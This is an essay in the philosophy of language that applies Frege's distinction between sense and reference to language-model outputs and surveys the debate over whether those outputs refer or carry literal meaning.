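# Sense and Reference in the Outputs of Language Models

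## Sense, reference and proposition

Sense and reference are two notions in the philosophy of language that the German mathematician and philosopher Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) distinguished in his 1892 article "On Sense and Reference". Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing it stands for, called its referent. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, but one presents it as a light before sunrise and the other as a light after sunset. Frege called this way of presenting a thing the expression's sense. He applied the distinction to sentences as well as names. Philosophers still disagree about whether names need a sense.

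Language models are computer programs that produce text, and they are the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their sentences about planets, novelists and tax law look like sentences written by people. One question is whether the models' sentences have a sense, beyond the things and facts they are about. This also matters in practice, because a person who audits a model's claims has to determine what a claim is before checking it against the world, and two sentences that require the same check may still make different claims.

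### Frege's puzzle about identity

Frege began from sentences of the forms "a = a" and "a = b". "The morning star is the morning star" is trivial and can be known without observation, but "The morning star is the evening star" reports an astronomical discovery. If a name only stands for its referent, both sentences relate Venus to itself, and it is hard to see how one of them could be informative. Frege said that the two sentences differ in "cognitive value".

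Frege had earlier given a different answer in the *Begriffsschrift* (1879), where he held that an identity sentence is about signs, so "a = b" means that "a" and "b" have the same content. Jeff Speaks (2011) explains the problems with this view in *Frege's theory of sense*. People choose signs arbitrarily, so an identity sentence would describe how people use names, which is not what the astronomers were studying. The view also implies that names stand for themselves in identity sentences but for objects in all other sentences. And the same puzzle arises in sentences without an identity sign. Someone could agree that she was looking at the morning star at dawn yesterday but deny that she was looking at the evening star. Frege concluded that a name must have some property besides its referent, and he called this property its sense.

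Speaks reconstructs a separate argument from Frege's remarks about understanding. To understand an expression is to know its meaning. So if two expressions have the same meaning, anyone who understands both will know that they do. But people can understand two expressions without knowing whether they have the same referent, as stargazers did with the two names for Venus. So two expressions can share a referent and differ in meaning, which means that meaning is not just the referent. The second step is the weakest, because perhaps a person can know what each of two words means without knowing that they mean the same. A philosopher who thinks that names have no sense will challenge it. Frege also argued from reports of belief, where replacing one name with another for the same thing seems able to turn a truth into a falsehood.

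### Sense, thought, tone and idea

Frege explained how a sense differs from its referent and from what goes on in someone's head with the example of someone looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon is like the referent. The image inside the telescope is like the sense, because it shows the Moon from only one standpoint but several observers can use it. The image on each observer's retina is like what Frege called an idea, which belongs to only one person. Frege wrote that a sense illuminates its referent "in a very one-sided fashion". To know the referent completely, we would have to be able to tell whether any given sense belongs to it, which he thought we could never do.

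Expressions with the same sense always have the same referent, but expressions with different senses can also share a referent, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus. An expression can also have a sense and no referent. For example, "the largest integer" is intelligible, although there is no such number.

Frege called the sense of a whole declarative sentence a thought. By this he meant the content that a thinker accepts, rejects or wonders about, not an episode of thinking. A thought depends on the senses of the words and on how the sentence combines them. Truth and falsity belong primarily to thoughts, and people call a sentence true because it expresses a true thought. Speakers can express the same sense with different force, as in Speaks's examples of stating that you are doing the course reading, asking whether you are, and ordering you to do it.

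Frege held that the sense of a sentence is a thought and its referent is its truth value, which he called the True or the False. He reasoned that the referent of a whole should depend only on the referents of its parts, so replacing a part with another that has the same referent should not change the referent of the whole. If we replace "the morning star" with "the evening star" in "The morning star is a body illuminated by the Sun", the thought changes, because someone could believe one sentence and not the other, but the truth value stays the same. Frege therefore took the truth value to be the referent. This sounds strange at first, because it means that all true sentences, such as "Snow is white" and "George Orwell wrote 1984", have the same referent.

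Sentences can differ in tone without differing in sense. Tone is the coloring that a choice of word, such as "steed" instead of "horse", gives to a sentence without affecting its truth value. A language model that rewrites a tax letter in a warmer voice may well change only the tone. The ideas that a word brings to a reader's mind are not part of its sense either. "Horse" may make one reader picture a racecourse and another remember a bad fall.

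Frege had a good argument that thoughts are not ideas. If they were, each person would have their own, and no two people could disagree about anything. They would be like two men disputing whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket. Speaks adds that many words, such as "of", have no associated mental image, and that mental images vary too much from person to person. Senses can't be pieces of language either, because speakers of different languages often share a thought. Frege concluded that thoughts belong to what he called a third realm, neither physical nor mental. In his view, the thought expressed by the Pythagorean theorem was true before anyone had it and doesn't depend on anyone having it.

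The third realm is the part of the theory that has held up worst. Hay (2022), in *Russell Contra Sense/Reference, the ‘Mont Blanc’ Correspondence*, points out that when Frege said people "grasp" senses, he gave a metaphor for the problem of how anyone gets to know such objects, not a solution to it. She also cites a complaint by Michael Dummett, a British commentator on Frege, that when Frege purports to give the sense of a word, he actually states its referent. These objections are fair, but the puzzle remains. Speaks separates the arguments that *something* must do certain jobs, such as explaining how an identity statement can be informative, from Frege's opinion about what sort of thing does them. A person can accept that something does these jobs and still reject the third realm, and most of what follows about language models assumes only that something does them.

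### The test for a difference of sense

Frege's arguments suggest a test by which two sentences differ in sense if a rational person who understands both could accept one while doubting the other. Hay quotes a careful version from Gareth Evans, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans requires that the person understand both sentences at the same time and that the combination of attitudes be coherent. He counts having no opinion on one of the sentences as a different attitude.

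Eric Blair was an English writer who published under the name George Orwell. Imagine a reader who owns a copy of *1984* with "George Orwell" on the cover, and who knows the name "Eric Blair" only from a list of former pupils of Eton, his school. She accepts "George Orwell wrote 1984". She doubts "Eric Blair wrote 1984". There is nothing wrong with her logic or her English. She lacks a piece of information, and by the test the two sentences express different thoughts. The same pattern appears in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* takes from the comics: Lois Lane accepts "Superman is strong", rejects "Clark Kent is strong", and does not seem irrational for it. (Frege's explanation of how we report her beliefs was that a name after "believes that" stands for its ordinary sense and not for the man.)

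Speaks explains why senses must obey this test. Suppose a rational person who understood two sentences with the same sense could hold one true and the other false. Something other than the sense would have to explain the difference in her attitudes, so the argument that took Frege from referents to senses would then take him from senses to some further thing. The test is therefore a condition on what may count as a sense. Anyone who proposes a candidate, whether a description in a speaker's mind or a pattern of numbers in a computer, has to show that it varies where rational attitudes can vary.

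The test is so fine that it separates "2 + 2 = 4" from "2 + 2 = the positive cube root of 64", since a competent person may have to work out the cube root before she accepts the second. One coherent doubter is enough to prove a difference in sense, but nobody can survey all possible thinkers to prove that two sentences have the same sense. The doubter must also be rational and understand both sentences. Someone who has never learned the word "cordate" (an animal with a heart) may doubt that all cordates have hearts, but her doubt comes from not knowing the word and proves nothing about sense. These conditions make the test hard to apply to a language model. If a program answers "yes" to the Orwell sentence and "no" to the Blair sentence, the test gives a result only after someone has shown that the program meets the conditions, or has found a substitute for them.

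### Three theories of what a sentence expresses

Philosophers use the word "proposition" for what a sentence expresses and what people believe or doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) introduces the notion with a German who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white". They use different words to say the same thing, and that thing is the proposition. Propositions are also what is true or false, and what is necessary or merely possible. Those who believe in propositions agree on nearly all of this, but they disagree about what propositions are and, relatedly, about their grain, which is how finely a theory divides one content from another.

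Frege held that propositions are thoughts, and on the usual interpretation the parts of a thought are the senses of words. Some senses are incomplete, or "unsaturated", much as the phrase "falls under" needs something before it and something after it, and these incomplete senses hold the thought together. The objects that the words refer to are not parts of the thought. In a letter of November 1904 to the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, Frege wrote that Mont Blanc with its snowfields is not part of the thought that Mont Blanc is more than 4,000 meters high. A reason he gave later in the letter is that "7" and "4 + 3" stand for the same number, but replacing one with the other in a sentence can change the thought expressed.

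Russell disagreed in December. He wrote that the mountain itself, snowfields and all, is "a component part" of what we assert about it, because otherwise we would know nothing about Mont Blanc. On this theory, a proposition consists of the objects, properties and relations that a sentence is about. If *o* is the man George Orwell, *W* is the relation of writing and *n* is the novel, then "George Orwell wrote 1984" expresses the structure [*o* [*W* [*n*]]]. "Eric Blair wrote 1984" expresses [*b* [*W* [*n*]]], where *b* is Eric Blair. Since *b* and *o* are the same man, the two sentences express the same structure.

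Hay thinks that this picture misreads Russell. In her view, his propositions contain transparent representatives of things, not the things themselves, and commentators have relied too heavily on one passage in one letter. Her warning about the letter is useful, but Russell's *Principles of Mathematics* (1903) also gives the usual reading some support, since he lists a man there among the things that may occur in a proposition. She is more persuasive on why Frege and Russell made no progress in their exchange. Russell dismissed the thought as "a private psychological matter", although Frege had denied that thoughts are private. Many philosophers today hold a version of the theory that a proposition about the mountain contains the mountain itself, whether or not Russell held it.

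The remaining theory grew out of work on the logic of necessity in the late 1950s and the 1960s. It uses possible situations, complete ways that things could have been, which the literature calls possible worlds. An expression's intension is a function from possible situations to what the expression picks out in each. "The number of planets" picks out eight in the actual situation and nine in a situation where the Sun has one more. For a sentence *S*, the intension yields true or false in each situation, so one can identify the proposition with the set

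$$\{\, w : S \text{ is true in } w \,\}$$

where *w* ranges over possible situations. To apply this to names we need to know whom they pick out in situations other than the actual one. The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued in the early 1970s that an ordinary name picks out the same individual in all of them. If he is right, "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" pick out one man throughout, and the two sentences are true in exactly the same situations. A description behaves differently. "The author of *Animal Farm* wrote 1984" is true in a situation where some friend of Blair's wrote both books, and "Eric Blair wrote 1984" is false there.

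| Theory of propositions | "George Orwell wrote 1984" | "Eric Blair wrote 1984" | How many propositions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frege: thoughts | the sense of "George Orwell" with the sense of "wrote 1984" | the sense of "Eric Blair" with the sense of "wrote 1984" | two |
| Russell: objects, properties and relations | the man, the relation of writing, the novel | the same man, relation and novel | one |
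| Sets of possible situations | every situation in which that man wrote that novel | the same set | one |

As the table shows, Russell's theory and the theory of situations treat names alike, but they differ on sentences that could not be false. "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brothers are male siblings" are both true in every possible situation, and there is only one set of all situations, so on the third theory they express the same proposition. Every truth of mathematics expresses that proposition too, so on this theory anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that there is no greatest natural number. Adding a necessary truth to a sentence also leaves its proposition unchanged, so "Eric Blair wrote 1984, and there is no greatest prime number" expresses the same proposition as "Eric Blair wrote 1984". Many philosophers took these results as evidence that sets of situations are too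 coarse to be what people believe. Russell's theory avoids them, because being a bachelor is part of one proposition and being a brother is part of another. But it cannot distinguish the proposition expressed by the Orwell sentence from the one expressed by the Blair sentence, and the reader with the Eton list needs a theory that can.

Russell's theory also has difficulty with false sentences, such as "George Orwell wrote *Ulysses*". If the proposition were simply Orwell's standing in the relation of writing to *Ulysses*, it would not exist, because he never stood in that relation to the book. The sentence would then express nothing, but it clearly expresses something false. We therefore have to distinguish the proposition, which exists whether or not the sentence is true, from the state of affairs of Orwell's having written the book, which obtains only if the sentence is true. Russell never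 settled what binds the man, the relation and the book together in a false proposition.

"The fact stated" is therefore ambiguous. If it means what a true sentence refers to, then for Frege it is a truth value, and all true sentences state the same fact. For Russell it is a state of affairs. He told Frege in the December letter that the reference of a proposition was "not the true, but a certain complex", and the complex for the Orwell sentence has nothing to do with snow. But Frege also wrote in 1918 that a fact is "a thought that is true", and on that usage the Orwell and Blair sentences state two facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *On the History of Philosophies of Facts* quotes this remark along with Dummett's comment that such facts belong with senses, not referents. The ambiguity is not peculiar to Frege, since the encyclopedia's main entry on facts lists true truth-bearers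 and obtaining states of affairs as two popular accounts of what facts are. States of affairs best suit an auditor who wants to distinguish the claim from the fact, because they separate Orwell's authorship from the color of snow and stay the same when "Blair" replaces "Orwell".

### How a language model turns text into numbers and back

A language model starts from surface form, the string of characters apart from any meaning. It breaks the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. In the transformer, the standard design, which Schüle (2024) describes in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, the vectors then pass through many layers of computation. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares every token with others in the text and adjusts its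 vector accordingly. Schüle's example is the word "play", which ends up with one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". The token "Blair" needs more adjustment than most, since it appears in texts about a novelist and in many more about a prime minister. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure.

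In symbols, the probability of a text of *T* tokens is a product of such steps:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

For example, after "George Orwell wrote", the factor for "1984" should be large and the factor for "quickly" small. The model learns these probabilities during training, when it repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text and an algorithm slightly adjusts its internal numbers after each error. Simply counting sequences would not work, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences of ten words, and nearly all of them have never occurred. Vectors help because words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so what the model learns about one word carries over to others like it. Developers of commercial models then adjust the outputs further, often with human ratings. Schüle judged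 that the methods in use in 2024 leave the core semantic abilities much as they were, though he notes that other philosophers disagree.

The procedure is not defined in terms of Venus, Orwell or truth, but the vectors inside a model, called its activations, may still carry information about such things. Researchers can test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. To build one for truth, they collect sentences labeled true or false, run each through the model, and record the vector *h* at some chosen layer. They then look for weights *w* and a constant *c* such that *w · h + c* is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones, and check the result on sentences not used in the fitting. Success shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label. It does not show that the model uses that information, and the probe may be detecting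 something that merely correlates with truth in the chosen sentences. Even a perfect probe for truth would give the same answer for the Orwell sentence, the Blair sentence and "Snow is white", because it would sort sentences by their truth values, which Frege called their referents, and would not show which thoughts they express.

### Three possible bearers of sense

Someone who asks whether a model's output has a sense could be asking about the public sentence, the model's internal state, or the reader's understanding.

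The case for sense is easiest to make for the public sentence. Frege wrote that everyone who knows the language grasps the sense of a proper name, which makes sense a feature of English or German rather than of the individual speaker. If so, "Eric Blair wrote 1984" expresses the same thought in a model's output as in a biography. But the sentence may have only derivative meaning, owed entirely to the people whose language it reuses. In that case, we can learn as little about the model from it as we can about a photocopier from a quotation it copied. The language may also not settle the sense of a name completely. The encyclopedia entry on belief reports, the source of the Lois Lane example, notes that different people plausibly associate different ways of thinking with the same name, so "the" sense of "Eric Blair" in English may be an idealization.

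An internal state is a more interesting candidate but a more awkward one, because Frege would not have called a state of one machine a sense. The state belongs to that machine at that time, which puts it closer to the retinal image in Frege's analogy than to the image in the telescope. The sensible question is whether the state is related to a sense in the way that a person's grasp of the sense is. For example, does the model have one state for the man as Orwell and another for the man as Blair, and do its later outputs depend on which state it is in? Different vectors for the two names would not be enough to show this, because the names are different strings and the vectors could differ because of spelling, tone or the words that usually appear near each name.

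The reader also interprets the sentence and draws conclusions from it. The woman with the Eton list learns something from "Eric Blair wrote 1984" that a biographer of Orwell does not, whether a person or a program produced the text. When a true sentence misleads, an auditor has to consider her understanding of it. But that understanding is evidence about her rather than about the source of the text, since a reader can find sense even in cracks on a wall if they happen to form letters.

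A yes for one of these bearers does not imply a yes for the others. If a machine that prints letters at random printed "Snow is white", an English reader would understand the sentence even though no state of the machine had anything to do with snow. "Schnee ist weiss" expresses a thought in German even when the person looking at it cannot read German. A model could represent Orwell and Blair differently in its internal states while the text it prints contains only "he".

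## Whether a language model's words refer to anything

"Eric Blair wrote *1984*" can be true only if "Eric Blair" refers to someone. In a biography, the name refers to the novelist. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether it also refers to him when a language model produces it. Much of the disagreement goes back to *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), in which the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means.

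### The argument from form

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. These intentions are mostly about things outside language, such as coconuts and planets. A language model learns from surface form and has no contact with those things, so it cannot connect the text to them or work out what its writers intended. Bender and Koller therefore conclude that learning to predict text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

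In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch retells Bender and Koller's example of a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people who live on land. The octopus may learn to imitate everything they say about coconuts, but it has never been on land and could not connect a sentence about coconuts with a coconut. Bender and Koller therefore hold that it does not know what "coconut" means.

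Skill at predicting text is poor evidence of reference. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, defends the view that models use words meaningfully, but he grants that a model trained on an invented language whose words stood for nothing would still predict that language well. He objects to inferring that a model has no access to meaning because its training data contain only form, since statistical analysis can recover properties that nobody marked in the data. For example, researchers found that the vectors for "man" and "woman" differ in roughly the same way as the vectors for "king" and "queen". Probes of BERT, an older language model, have also recovered information about which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. But these are all relations between words, not the relation between the name "Blair" and the man, so they don't refute the argument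 that a model's words fail to refer.

The octopus example is about knowledge, though, and perhaps a word can refer even if its user knows very little. Koch notes that Bender and Koller do not distinguish meaning from reference. What a speaker refers to can also differ from what her words refer to. In an example from Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, a neighbor admires a wolfhound in a nearby yard and says "That deerhound is beautiful". She refers to the wolfhound, but her word "deerhound" refers to a different breed. Koch and Green argue only that the words in a model's output refer, and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything.

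### Kripke's chains of communication

One theory of names would make reference very hard for a language model. It holds that a name refers to whoever fits the description its users associate with it. Kripke attributed the theory to Frege and Russell, with the description as the name's sense, though scholars disagree about whether Frege held it. If the theory is correct, a speaker has to grasp an identifying sense before she can refer to anyone.

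Kripke argued that names do not work this way, and Koch adapts one of his arguments. Martha has lived for years in a remote part of the South Pacific and has never heard of Barack Obama. Then a conspiracy theorist tells her that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. Martha can now repeat this to others, or ask who Obama is and whether he is still alive. When she does, she is talking about Obama, although the only thing she has heard about him is false. No description that she knows picks him out. (Defenders of the description theory have replied by changing the kind of description, and the debate continues.)

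Kripke proposed instead that a name refers through a chain of communication. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who pass the name on to other people. Someone who has heard of Richard Feynman can refer to him even if he could not tell Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist. Someone starts a chain by naming a thing in its presence or by introducing the name with a description. To join the chain later, a speaker has to hear the name from someone who already uses it and, Kripke thought, intend to use it with the same referent. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark has no such intention, so his "Napoleon" does not refer to the emperor.

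Externalist views hold that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker. On these views, reference is easy for people, who can talk about Aristotle or Feynman after overhearing a single remark about him.

### Models as links in the chain

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied externalism to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). The names in a model's training texts already referred to things, because the people who wrote those texts belonged to chains of communication. The model's inputs are therefore "strings of symbols with certain natural histories", as Mandelkern and Linzen put it, and not just bare form. If referring with a name takes little more than the right connection to this history, a model's names can refer too.

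To show how little a speaker needs in order to refer to someone by name, Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Luke, who reads an article consisting of the single sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, and nobody would take him to have said something true about Gödel. A model that has learned the name from text is in a similar position. But Luke can intend to use the name as it is used in the article, and it is unclear whether a model can. Mandelkern and Linzen say that if reference requires such an intention, it must be a lightweight one, such as a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. They do not claim to have a clear argument that models can have this intention, but they see none that models cannot.

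Koch tries to explain reference without this intention. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that language models have no mental states, and he separates learning a name from using it later. People use familiar names automatically, so requiring an intention about reference each time would be too demanding. It is enough that the speaker does not form a conflicting intention like the aardvark owner's. A system without intentions meets this condition because it cannot form a conflicting one.

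Learning the name requires more, because something has to ensure that the learner's future use will continue other people's past use. In a person, this is the intention to refer to whomever the others refer to. Koch says that training ensures it in a model, because training builds a system that applies words as the training texts do. Kripke introduced the intention to exclude cases like the aardvark, but building a system in which such cases do not arise also excludes them. Koch admits that current models follow human usage only contingently, since someone could train a system to deviate from it. He extends the argument to words for social kinds, such as "money", and to words such as "water" and "gold", which Kripke thought people introduce by pointing to samples and then pass on like names.

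### Green's reply to Koch

Green agrees with Koch's conclusion but thinks his argument for it is needlessly controversial. Koch says models apply words in "just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Green doubts this, because models learn from statistical distributions, which does not appear to be how people learn, and because they cannot do much of what people do with words, such as look at a beach ball and describe it as red. On Koch's own assumptions, models also cannot apologize or warn anyone.

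I̶t is not obvious that these differences matter.

Koch's argument requires only that the referents carry over from the texts to the model, and a learner with a very different mechanism could still preserve them. Green allows that a weaker claim, such as "largely the same way", might be enough.

His objection about intentions is more serious. Koch considers only explicit intentions and the absence of conflicting ones, but most human intentions are implicit, like those that guide walking and eating. Suppose someone has used the name "Obama" several times and then says she had no intention of referring to anyone. We would doubt that she had been talking about the former president, although she meets Koch's condition for later uses.

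Green's own argument starts from J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as words of a certain vocabulary and grammar. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks") without knowing what it means, as long as he was sensitive to the fact that it consists of a noun and a verb. Other people could quote him and judge whether what he said was true, so the words must have kept their meaning. Dust that settled on the floor in the same shape would not form words, because grammar would have played no part in producing the shape. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings, and that the names among them refer. Unlike Koch's argument, Green's covers words such as "and" and "must" as well as names.

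The weak point is the step from grammar to vocabulary, because sensitivity to nouns and verbs does not explain why "mbwa" stands for dogs. The obvious explanation is that Green got the word from Swahili speakers, who use it for dogs, which is again a chain of use. His account is broader than Koch's, but it probably needs a similar explanation of where the words came from.

### Whether a word's history is enough

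In *Language Models and Externalism* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2025), a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Ostertag denies that a word's history alone can ground its reference. He calls the opposite view "naïve externalism" and points out that Kripke did not hold it. Kripke's chains consist of people who each intend to preserve a referent, and without these intentions a chain is only a series of causes and effects.

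Ostertag also argues that a word's history does not single out the right referent. Mandelkern and Linzen use the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain XYZ, a different liquid that looks the same as water. "Water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, even among people who know no chemistry. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by the word's history, which involves H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

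Ostertag replies that an explanation of why something is so has to explain why it is so *rather than* something else, by citing a difference between the two. If only John had syphilis, untreated syphilis can explain why he developed paresis and José did not, even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop it. Similarly, history can explain why our word "water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O rather than XYZ, but not why it refers to H<sub>2</sub>O rather than oxygen, because oxygen was also present wherever people used "water" for H<sub>2</sub>O.

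Chemists do not use "water" only for pure samples of H<sub>2</sub>O. They ask for a glass of water at lunch, and even in the laboratory the word covers different things when a chemist needs a warm bath and when she is studying isotopes. If ordinary speakers refer only to pure H<sub>2</sub>O by deferring to chemists, they must defer to only the right subset of chemists' uses. Ostertag doubts that anyone can explain how they do so without mentioning beliefs or abilities to tell things apart.

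The oxygen objection is a good objection to a complete theory of reference based on history. It is a weaker objection to the claim that language models' words refer, because it concerns how "water" first got its referent. Human speakers had settled that, somehow, long before anyone trained a model, so a defender of reference in models can say that the models inherit the referent without explaining how it was settled. Ostertag's point about intentions is harder to avoid because it concerns inheritance itself. He concludes that nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring if models can have intentions to refer, or if reference does not require deference to other people's usage, but he doubts that either condition holds.

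### Naming practices and functions

Some philosophers look for meaning in a model's internal states first. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training on human feedback can give a model the function of matching its outputs to the world, because raters care whether the outputs are true. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage of training should determine whether the outputs have meaning, when models already write impressive text without it. He thinks we should instead apply theories of what it takes to use a public language, since models appear to be using one.

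One such theory comes from Gareth Evans. Each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers can meet the thing and add information about it, while consumers take their information from the practice. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. They have stored a great deal of the associated information, since they can answer questions about a name's bearer and rephrase or expand the answers. On this account, models depend on producers, as people do when they talk about historical figures.

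Evans still required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular practice, and Grindrod removes this requirement. The requirement served mainly to settle which practice a speaker is engaged in when several things share a name. Grindrod mentions that the later course of the conversation could instead help determine what the name referred to.

Grindrod also uses the work of Ruth Millikan, who explains meaning by function. People keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. A declarative sentence, for example, has the function of giving the hearer a true belief, which it does by corresponding to a state of affairs. An utterance gets its meaning from this history of reproduction, whatever the speaker has in mind. But the word's function has to help explain why it appeared on that occasion, and it doesn't if an ant happens to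 trace the word in the sand. Grindrod thinks the function does help explain why a large language model produces a word, because training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use it. He denies that this is true of a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before it.

Wheeler appeals to the intentions of a model's designers, which is attractive because designers have intentions even if their models do not. They can intend a chatbot to write English, which may help explain why its words are English words. But they have no intentions about a particular use of the name "Aristotle" in its output, so they cannot settle which Aristotle that use refers to.

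### Derivative meaning

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how much meaning a text could have if the system that produced it had no beliefs, desires or intentions. They start with the example of a photocopier. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", she refers to the poet, and so does the word on any photocopy of her page, even if the page accidentally fell into a malfunctioning copier that nobody was operating. The copied word has derivative reference because of its causal connection with the original.

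Lederman and Mahowald extend this to n-gram models, programs that choose each word according to the *n* − 1 words before it. If *n* is large enough, say 1,000, the program copies passages from its data, and the copies mean what the originals meant. If *n* is 1, the program draws single words at random. They think of each draw as copying one particular word from the data, so "Shakespeare" in the output still refers to Shakespeare. But if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that this would not be a meaningful sentence, because its words came together by accident and the string did not inherit the "glue" that holds a sentence together.

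For new sentences, they imagine a program that takes a sentence and replaces each name in it with another name from its data. Given a sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, but it seems to be meaningful, even if nobody has ever thought it before. The name comes from one part of the data and the structure from another, and the program reliably preserves the structure. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a new text can have derivative meaning if the system is causally sensitive to the relevant higher-level features of its data. (A name that a model invents for a new thing is harder to explain in this way, because no original use exists.)

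Grindrod would not count a bigram model's words as meaningful, while Lederman and Mahowald accept that words can refer even when they come from a program that ignores context. They disagree partly because they are looking for different kinds of meaning. Grindrod wants models to use words meaningfully in their own right. Lederman and Mahowald call this "basic" meaning and define it so that only beings with beliefs, desires and intentions can have it, which makes the reference they accept in programs derivative. Derivative reference is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whom a sentence is about.

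### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all of this. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models do not have them.

If both are true, a model's sentences have no literal meaning. This is a much stronger conclusion than saying that models don't understand what they output.

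Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the need for intentions with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita says this because she believes a flying mammal is stuck there. The object is actually a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see, and they take her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge what she said to be false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though everyone around her interpreted it differently. They find the same dependence on intention in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", where "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker is comparing him with other children his age, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

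Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to words that are not ambiguous. Any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about part of a car in British English, and the speaker's intention determines which English she is speaking. It is enough that she has a concept corresponding to the word and that a thought containing this concept explains why she spoke. They do not require her to make a conscious decision.

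They give several reasons to think that models lack even these implicit attitudes. A model's tokens depend on how often strings of characters occur, so they need not be words or other units of meaning. The token for "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about mammals or baseball. Engineers also train transformers on proteins and brain scans, and nothing in the computation marks its input as language. Training rewards models only for predicting tokens. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and expresses that belief. They argue that a model has no memories of places or trains, only statistics about tokens. It chooses tokens partly at random, so it may give inconsistent answers to the same question.

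### Their answers to externalists and others

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept much of externalism, including that Luke can refer to Peano while knowing nothing true about him. But Kripke required an intention to defer, and they add that no one could tell from a general intention to belong to a linguistic community which kind of bat a speaker meant.

They also consider Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's theory that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a system has received under that name. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the dominant source in the training data, a model that told a customer called Muhammad his credit score would, on this theory, be referring to the boxer.

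Other philosophers hold that a word's meaning is its role in reasoning, which would not require contact with the world. The easiest case is "and". Someone who means "and" by a word will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer each of A and B from "A and B". Perhaps a model that follows this pattern means "and" too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have the same structure without meaning anything. The pattern gives the meaning of "and" only if A and B already express propositions, and they have argued that a model's outputs do not.

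Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a language model's outputs seem meaningful because readers give them "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because this makes the answer relevant and likely to be true. She may learn something from the answer, even though on their view nothing determined what "bat" meant.

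Hattiangadi and Schoubye pose a dilemma for Lederman and Mahowald, who say that models are sensitive to whether a text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye restate this as whether someone could understand the text according to the conventions of a language. They argue that if this requires only that a reader can find an interpretation, it gives the outputs no more than ersatz meaning. If the reader's interpretation has to match what the producer meant, the outputs are unintelligible, because the model that produced them meant nothing.

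They add a thought experiment about English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If people had written the training data in English*, with the same statistics, the model would have learned the same parameters and produced the same strings. They conclude that models are not sensitive to intelligibility at all.

### Replies to the two premises

The bat example shows that a speaker's intention can settle what a word means, but not that the word means nothing without one. Without an intention, "bat" might be undecided between two conventional meanings rather than meaningless. Green accepts this result for "Aristotle", which could refer to the philosopher or to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. A mention of the four causes may settle which man the name refers to, but sometimes the reference remains undecided.

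We may need intentions somewhere to explain why the word has those conventional meanings at all. But Grindrod cites an argument by Emma Borg that intentions could be necessary to establish a convention without accompanying every later use of it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because Carson had the intentions and the copier preserved her text. They therefore cannot require intentions in the machine that printed the words. The remaining question is whether training a model preserves meaning as copying does.

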